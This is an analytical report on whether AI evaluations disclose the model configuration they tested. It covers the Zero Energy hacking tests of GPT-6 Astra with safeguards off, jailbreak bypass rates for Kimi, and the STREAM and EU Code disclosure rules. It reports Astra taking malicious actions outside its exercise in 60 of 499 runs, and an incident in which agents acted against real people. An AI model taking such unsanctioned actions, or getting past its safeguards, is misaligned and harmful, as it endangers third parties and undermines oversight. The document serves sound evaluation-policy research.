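Kimi's refusals are easy to get around. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, a FAR.AI study, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its refusals. These rates measure the model's willingness to answer, not how accurate or useful its answers were.

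Hardware is a bigger obstacle for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Kimi's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, a report on the Chinese technology site ITHome. Few individuals could run the model themselves, and retraining it would take even more computing power.

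The same report reproduces a benchmark table in which the scores for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are labeled "w/ fallback". On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Kimi scored 65.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 57.9%. Given that label, the gap may not reflect a difference between the two models' weights.

Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026. Amazon (2026) marks which results in the launch tables come from independent leaderboards and which come from its own tests, but the key to the main table doesn't cover fallback, although the table includes Claude Fable 5.2.

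Outside testers can fill some of these gaps without the developer's help. Anyone with enough computing power, including a government institute, can download Kimi or Ergo and make a helpful-only or domain-trained version. For a closed model, testers need the developer to provide such a version.

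## The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two closed models from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. In December 2026, it reported that both had broken into a simulated company network without human help in every run that finished.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI states right after the results that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", as they are in public use. Few of the system cards in the earlier sections state the configuration so close to the scores.

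### The runs

Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave them no instructions on how to do it.

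| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model | Failed every attempt | – | – |

The run counts come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If that run counted as a failure, the success rate would still be 92%. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do this about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

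### How each condition affects the result

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main caveats from AISI's technical report. The table adds whether each condition probably raises or lowers the success rate and which question it bears on.

| Condition | Likely effect on success | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Raises it, compared with the public product | What could the model do if its safeguards failed or someone stole the weights? |
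| No people or AI responding to the attack | Raises it | Would the attack work on a company that watches its network? |
| Hardened network with no planted way in | Lowers it, compared with AISI's earlier ranges | Can the model find its own route through good defenses? |
| Setup error that improved the starting position | Raises it | Could the model get in from outside? |
| Some Windows protections off, and no security updates from September 2026 or later | Raises it | Would a fully protected, up-to-date network hold? |
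| Small network with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear | How far does the result apply to ordinary companies? |
| No human help, and limited tools and budget | Lowers it | What could a skilled attacker do with the model? |

The setup error matters more than its place in a list of caveats suggests. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones, so the test provides little evidence of how often they would have got through that first stage.

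The network had automated protection software but no security team, which also matters because a team would have time to notice something during a median attack of 15 or 43 hours. It would have much less time during GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

AISI deliberately put no weakness in Zero Energy, the hardened network, for models to find. Success there is therefore better evidence that a model can work out an attack by itself than success on earlier ranges that contained one. Those ranges include "The Last Ones", a weakly defended network that AISI also used to test Mythos 5. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

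The effect of the network's simplicity is hard to judge. Real users make mistakes and old systems have known flaws, which would help an attacker. But many companies rely on cloud identity and security services, and the test did not measure how the models would do against those.

AISI says that better tools, a larger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results. It did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

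### Which safeguards AISI turned off

"Cyber safeguards disabled" could mean that only the external classifiers were off, or that AISI also had a version without refusal training. AISI's usual practice suggests that only the classifiers were off. CyberScoop quotes AISI as saying that, in another test, it had deliberately disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, "as was standard in our cyber testing". AISI's *Incident Report* on that test says that "some safety filters" are off in such work.

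Whether the models still had their refusal training hardly matters for the two Astra models, because both completed the attack every time and so weren't refusing. It matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's statement about safeguards appears to cover all three models, so classifiers probably didn't cause Sol's failures. But if Sol still had its refusal training, some of those failures could have been refusals, which would make the gap in ability between Sol and the newer models smaller than it looks.

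AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Later training could have changed the model slightly before release, but this is a smaller uncertainty.

### What the test adds to OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal.

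OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the upcoming Astra was Critical, and it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical when it released the model on September 3. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating at its launch in November.

AISI says its results support both ratings. Zero Energy is mainly evidence about the second condition, since the models were given a goal and a hardened network with no planted route. It doesn't quite show an attack "from start to finish", because the setup error let the models skip the opening stage. A test on one simulated network without defenders also can't establish what would happen against hardened targets in general.

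OpenAI's own evidence is stronger on the first condition. Its experts gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a widely used browser and supervised it only to ensure safety and check the results. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found new flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

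The security company Irregular got more mixed results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The rating still seems justified, because either condition is enough and the browser and operating-system attacks are direct evidence that Astra meets the first.

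### The configuration behind the rating

OpenAI names the tested configuration in many parts of the GPT-6 Astra card, but not in the part that supports the cyber rating.

| Part of the card | Configuration stated |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests in chat | Model without system-level safeguards |
| Prompt injection tests by Gray Swan | "Safeguards-enabled checkpoint" |
| Biology tests for the High level | Model that sometimes refuses, with a second score that counts refusals as successes |
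| New biology tests for the Critical level | Helpful-only version, usually alongside the ordinary one |
| SecureBio's biological capability tests | Pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints, production classifiers off |
| Test of whether the model cheats on hacking tasks | No cyber safeguards |
| Hacking ability | Not stated |

In the biology tests, whether Astra reached OpenAI's warning level depended on how refusals were scored. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, below the warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and partial safe answers as successes, which changed the result on 16 questions, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI gives no such adjustment in its discussion of the hacking tests.

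The missing label does not undermine OpenAI's rating. Any safeguards that were on could only have lowered Astra's scores, and OpenAI still judged the scores high enough for its top rating, Critical. The same omission would be serious if OpenAI had rated the model below Critical.

### What a customer can do

The Critical rating and the Zero Energy result describe what GPT-6 Astra can do with few or no safeguards. In the released product, the model is trained to refuse harmful cyber requests, system-level monitors look for misuse, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts. A Zero Energy run involves hours of obvious hacking, which would give the monitors many chances to intervene.

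OpenAI separately reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It presents this as an improvement in the model itself. If these tests left out the production safeguards, as the jailbreak tests in the system card did, the figure measures how well the model's refusal training resists jailbreaks, and the released product should be harder to misuse than the model tested.

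Multiplying the 8.5% of jailbreaks that get past the refusals by the model's 100% success rate doesn't give an attacker's chance of breaking into a network like Zero Energy. The chance could be lower than 8.5%, because a jailbreak that gets one harmful answer may not keep the model cooperating through a 15-hour attack, and the figure probably doesn't account for the outer safeguards. It could also be higher, because a persistent attacker can try many jailbreaks and use the best one.

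Measuring the customer's chances would require running the same kind of attack against the full product, with skilled people trying to get around its safeguards. AISI has done related work before, including attacking the final safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included safeguard assessments as well as hacking tests.

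AISI told the models to break in, so the Zero Energy result also doesn't show whether a model would attack anything on its own initiative. AISI tested that separately by giving GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. All the targets were simulated. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so it could behave differently in a real one.

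Testing with safeguards off can cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers. It accepted that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behavior. The incident is evidence of how models can act in that configuration, but it is a poor guide to how often customers would see such behavior.

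### How news reports described the test

None of five news reports on Zero Energy mentions the safeguards in its headline. They differ in how soon a reader learns that the safeguards were off.

| Report | Where the condition appears |
|---|---|
| Thesis9 | First paragraph, with the missing defenders and the setup error |
| Constantin, The Next Web | Line below the headline, and again under its own subheading |
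| Zorz, Help Net Security | First item in a list of caveats, after the results |
| Shanklin, Engadget | Absent from the headline and summary line |
| EconoTimes | Absent from the headline, the line below it and the opening sentences |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) is the clearest account. It answers the question in its title with "Yes, in a test setting" and then explains that the result doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

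The headline *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) is accurate, but someone who reads no further could easily conclude that anyone with an OpenAI account can now break into a well-protected company in an afternoon. It might instead read "With safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test". That wording describes an ability that OpenAI has to keep under control, not what customers can do.

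"Five hours" is also misleading because it is the time of the fastest of 12 runs. The median was almost three times as long. Constantin's headline uses the five-hour figure too.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, also left out the condition when he announced the results on X. He wrote that the models "blew through" the tests and that AISI had expected the range to hold for much longer, but the post, as Constantin quotes it, doesn't mention safeguards. Engadget's summary line repeats the remark about how long AISI expected the range to last, so press coverage can easily leave out a condition that a short official post omits.

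A reader who does see "safeguards off" could make the opposite mistake and dismiss the result as artificial. The NCSC responded to the result by urging organizations to reassess their risks. This advice is reasonable even if OpenAI's safeguards work well, because companies also have to defend against attackers who bypass them or use another model that has none.

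## The STREAM standard and the EU Code of Practice: what must be disclosed

The UK AI Security Institute voluntarily disclosed alongside its Zero Energy results that the models' safeguards were off. Two voluntary documents describe what AI developers should disclose about the versions they test. STREAM, which a group of researchers published in August 2025, is a checklist for public reports. The EU's Code of Practice, from July 2025, mainly covers what developers tell a regulator, and developers can use it to show that they comply with a binding law.

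### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They cite FAR.AI's argument for reporting results from before and after mitigations. Version 1 has 28 criteria, which range from the number of test questions to how the developer interpreted the scores. It applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It was not written for expert red teaming or uplift trials, although many of the same details matter there.

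A system card earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies, provided it contains everything in the criterion's minimum. Graders score each test separately and count only what is in the card itself, so a detail that appears only in a benchmark's original paper earns no points. The scores measure how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was or whether the model is safe.

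Three of the criteria concern the configuration.

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3(i): versions tested | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the deployed model, and whether each had all the deployment safeguards or fewer | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their abilities differ from the deployed model's |
| 3(ii): safeguards during the test | Which safeguards were on in each test, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they didn't; how far refusals affected the results |
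| 4(iii): other test conditions | Results under major variations that matter for safety, such as different safeguards or tools, or a statement that there were none | Figures in text, a table or a clearly labeled graph; or a reason for testing no variations |

McCaslin and colleagues include 3(i) because earlier snapshots are often less capable than the deployed model, so their results may not apply to it. Ideally, they would have developers test models both with and without safeguards. They include 3(ii) because safeguards can mask ability. For example, if a developer uses "unlearning" to make a model forget hazardous material, testers may conclude that the knowledge is gone when an attacker could still recover it. The results covered by 4(iii) help readers see what causes dangerous answers. Reporting them routinely would also make it harder for developers to publish only the most flattering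 result.

The estimate in 3(i) can be rough. A developer could describe the likely difference in words, or run both versions on a benchmark that is still hard for them.

None of the three criteria requires a developer to test a second configuration. Under 4(iii), a developer that tests only one can get full credit by saying so and explaining why. STREAM's sample answer for this criterion compares three runs of the same final model. The average score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% as the testers add scaffolding, computing resources and repeated attempts, but the listed variations don't include changes to the safeguards. A developer could therefore follow this example and still not show readers how its safeguards affect the results.

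### Two versions of the same criteria

McCaslin and colleagues set out the criteria twice, first with explanations and then as a line-by-line checklist for graders. The two versions differ on configuration.

The minimum in the explanation of 3(ii) includes naming the safeguards that were on in each test. The checklist sets a lower minimum, which is a list of the relevant safeguards somewhere in the card and a statement about attempts to bypass them, and counts naming the safeguards that were on for each tested version toward full credit. Under the checklist, a developer could therefore earn half a point without saying which safeguards were on in any test.

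Criterion 3(i) only partly fills this gap. It requires the developer to say whether a version had the full set of safeguards or a reduced one, but "reduced" could describe either a helpful-only model or a refusal-trained model with its classifiers off. Those two versions scored 60 and 12 in the first section's invented example.

The checklist for 4(iii) doesn't include safeguards in its examples of test variations, but to get full credit, the developer has to confirm whether the published score is the highest it obtained under any condition. This is useful because a reader who knows that a score is the highest of several won't mistake it for typical performance.

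### Marking a passage from the Mythos 5 card

The table applies the checklist to what Anthropic disclosed in the Claude Mythos 5 card about its automated tests on known biological weapons. Anthropic ran these tests on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The marks are an illustration, not a published grading, and another grader could disagree with some of them.

| Line | What the developer must disclose | What Anthropic disclosed | Mark |
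|---|---|---|---|
| 3(i)A, minimum | Whether a tested version was the deployed one | These tests used an earlier snapshot | Met |
| 3(i)B, minimum | Which versions had all the safeguards and which had fewer | The snapshot was helpful-only, with its safeguards "trained away" | Met |
| 3(i)C, full credit | An estimate of the difference in ability from the deployed model | It expected the two to be "broadly similar" | Met, but without a direct comparison |
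| 3(i)D, full credit | A clear and consistent label for the version in this test | "Helpful-only" | Met |
| 3(ii)A, minimum | A list of the relevant safeguards | Refusal training and added classifiers | Met |
| 3(ii)B, minimum | Whether testers tried to bypass the safeguards; or a labeled version without safeguards, with its results beside those of a safeguarded version | A labeled helpful-only version, but no score for a safeguarded one | Not met |
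| 3(ii)C, full credit | Which safeguards were on for this version | Safeguards trained away; the classifiers were presumably off too | Met, on a generous reading |
| 3(ii)D, full credit | How hard testers tried to bypass the safeguards, or why they didn't | It used a helpful-only version, so there was little to bypass | Met by implication |
| 3(ii)E, full credit | How far refusals affected the results | In 1,700 transcripts, the model meant to hold back in two | Met, though without a count of refusals |

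The passage earns a full point for 3(i). On a strict reading, it earns nothing for 3(ii), because it doesn't meet one of the minimum requirements in the checklist. It could earn a full point for 3(ii) if graders used the explanation instead. The explanation requires a developer that tests only a version with reduced safeguards to disclose this, but not to publish a second score.

The stricter rule identifies a real gap, since these tests don't show how much the released model's safeguards reduce its dangerous help. But zero is a harsh mark for a passage that answers most of the other questions. xAI's single sentence about removing safeguards before testing Grok 4's dual-use abilities would probably also get zero for 3(ii), so someone who saw only the marks would think the two companies had disclosed equally little.

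### How three real cards scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed from spring 2025.

The o3 card at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological threats. No test in the Opus 4 card reached more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini card more than 5 of 19. Developers could improve by copying each other, because 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied somewhere in the three cards. None of the cards gave an example question or full details of elicitation. Reed and colleagues give the marks for 3(i) and 3(ii) in a chart and accompanying files, but mostly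 discuss other criteria in the text.

One of their examples shows that the version of the test can matter as much as the version of the model. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later ran a harder version in which models had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that someone who read only the o3 card would have missed.

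The grading required judgment. Two of the researchers usually marked each test independently, then all three discussed the differences and sometimes settled them by vote. They also invited the companies to raise disagreements. All three cards came out before STREAM, so the marks can't show whether the standard has changed what developers report. Version 1 of STREAM was still the latest in October 2025.

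### What the EU Code requires developers to compare

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of the most advanced models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, independent experts prepared the Code, and following it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

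The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had the plainest rule about configuration. The European Commission announced this draft on December 19, 2024 (*Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). Under it, developers would write a Model Report for each model and compare its risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". A proposed performance indicator set a target of 100%, meaning developers would make this comparison for every systemic risk they had identified. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all such indicators, and its drafters said the final Code would not contain any.

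The final text came out on July 10, 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks. The final text keeps the comparison but changes one side, so developers now compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited".

The new wording makes strong elicitation part of the risk comparison, whereas the draft called for appropriate elicitation in its general rules on model evaluations. The final Code requires developers to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers and to reduce the chance that the model sandbags.

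But "fully elicited" doesn't mean that refusal training is off, so a developer could claim to have met the standard by carefully refining prompts for a model that still refuses. Other parts of the Code make that claim difficult to defend. Testing teams should get access, as appropriate, to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. They also need enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that would lower the scores. The glossary's definition of "model" generally includes versions with few or no mitigations.

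The comparison could be very short, because the Code allows developers to express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer could write that the risk is critical for the fully elicited model and moderate with mitigations, without giving a test score.

A more useful requirement for interpreting scores is that the Model Report must include all test results relevant to systemic risk, describe how testers elicited the model, and explain how scores compare across versions and test settings. In the invented example, the developer would have to report the scores of 60, 12 and 1 and explain the differences.

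The developer must also provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples could reveal a problem even if a label is missing. If the model refused 80% of the questions, the chance that five samples would include at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.2^5, or more than 99.9%. If it refused 10%, the chance would be only 41% (1 − 0.9^5), but the regulator can ask for more samples.

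### Giving outsiders the version with the fewest safeguards

Before release, the Code normally requires testing by independent evaluators as well as the developer's own teams, and the evaluators should get the same kind of access as those teams. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations for the risk in question.

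In both cases, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code gives a helpful-only model as an example, with the qualifier "if it exists". A developer that has never made a helpful-only model could therefore offer a refusal-trained one with its filters off, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rules on elicitation might still lead it to make one, since they list fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's abilities. To limit the risk of theft, developers can provide access through an API and set stricter security rules for this version than for the public one.

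These duties don't apply to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, though the Code allows a negligible margin and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.

Mixing up configurations could have legal consequences. A developer that compared the invented model's refusal-trained score of 12 with its predecessor's helpful-only score of 45 might wrongly conclude that the new model qualified for the exemption. The benchmarks must meet the Code's elicitation standards, which should prevent this mistake. If they didn't prevent it, the developer could skip the independent tests, withhold the less restricted version from outsiders and publish no summary of its Model Report.

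### Who sees the results

Developers must give the full Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market. They can redact only what national security law requires.

A developer acting in good faith can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim one first. The interim report has to justify the release and describe any major changes in the risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the detailed test results. The AI Office might therefore not learn which version of the model produced the scores until three weeks after the public started using it.

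The public is entitled to much less. Developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the results and mitigations at a high level, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken their safeguards. A developer could follow the Code and still publish a model card that omits which version of the model it tested.

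Independent evaluators may be able to tell the public more. When they test a model after its release, the developer generally can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. They could say which configuration they tested, as the UK institute did for Zero Energy.

*EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), from the technology law society SCL, reports that the AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. The Office's powers over new models began on August 2, 2026. It does not appear to have announced any penalty or order over how a developer labeled its test results, though it may have asked developers for corrections privately.

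The AI Office also needs enough staff to notice when a label is missing. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, even though they assumed the chapter's duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

In the United States, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act explicitly requires developers to name the tested configuration. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks, which might cover a developer that presented a safeguarded model's score as the most the model's weights could do. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone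 further by requiring developers to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that bring it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

### What a label would cost

Developers have reasonable objections to some kinds of disclosure, but most of those objections apply much less to a one-line label. The table separates three requests that are easy to confuse.

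| Request | Extra work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Name the configuration already tested | One line for each test or group of tests | Very small |
| Publish scores for two configurations | A second run, which is cheap for automated tests and expensive for trials with people | Attackers may learn which safeguards matter most |
| Make a helpful-only model | More training, testing and security | Theft, or misuse by an insider |

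An early version of the EU Code would have required the Model Report to match the documents that a company used for its internal decisions. The drafters removed this requirement. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that some respondents found it onerous. It might also have led legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks.

That concern was sensible for internal documents, but a developer has to choose a configuration before running a test, so it already has the information a label needs. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. In their template, a developer describes each model version once and names the relevant one beside each test. If the classifiers were off, the line for Mythos 5's tests on known biological weapons could read: "Earlier helpful-only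 snapshot, refusals trained away, classifiers off, no jailbreaks attempted."

Accurate labels take some care. For example, Anthropic had to correct several scores it had published under the name Mythos instead of Fable. But a company that can't say which version produced a score will also have trouble using that score in its own decisions.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold other details. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that reports on biological tests could draw attention to ways of misusing AI, and proposes three tiers of disclosure to balance this risk against the benefits of openness. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of information that could be dangerous to publish, such as how to acquire a weapon or little-known facts about a pathogen. Stating that the tested model was helpful-only and had its classifiers off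 reveals nothing of this kind.

A label might reveal that a company has a helpful-only model, which thieves could want to steal. Several leading developers already say publicly that they have made one, so the label adds little risk for them. A smaller company with weak security could have more reason to worry, although it would do better to improve its security than to rely on keeping the model secret.

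The concern about weak points applies mainly to details that go beyond the label. If a developer described a successful jailbreak, attackers could copy it, and they could use separate scores for each layer of safeguards to decide which layer to attack first. STREAM lets developers keep such details out of the card if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body confirms the relevant facts. The developer could still say publicly which safeguards were on.

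Developers may also be reluctant to disclose because of publicity. A high helpful-only score could produce alarming headlines about a product that refuses the same requests, as some of the Zero Energy coverage shows. Leaving out the label would make that misunderstanding more likely, so it is better to put the label in the same sentence or table row as the score.
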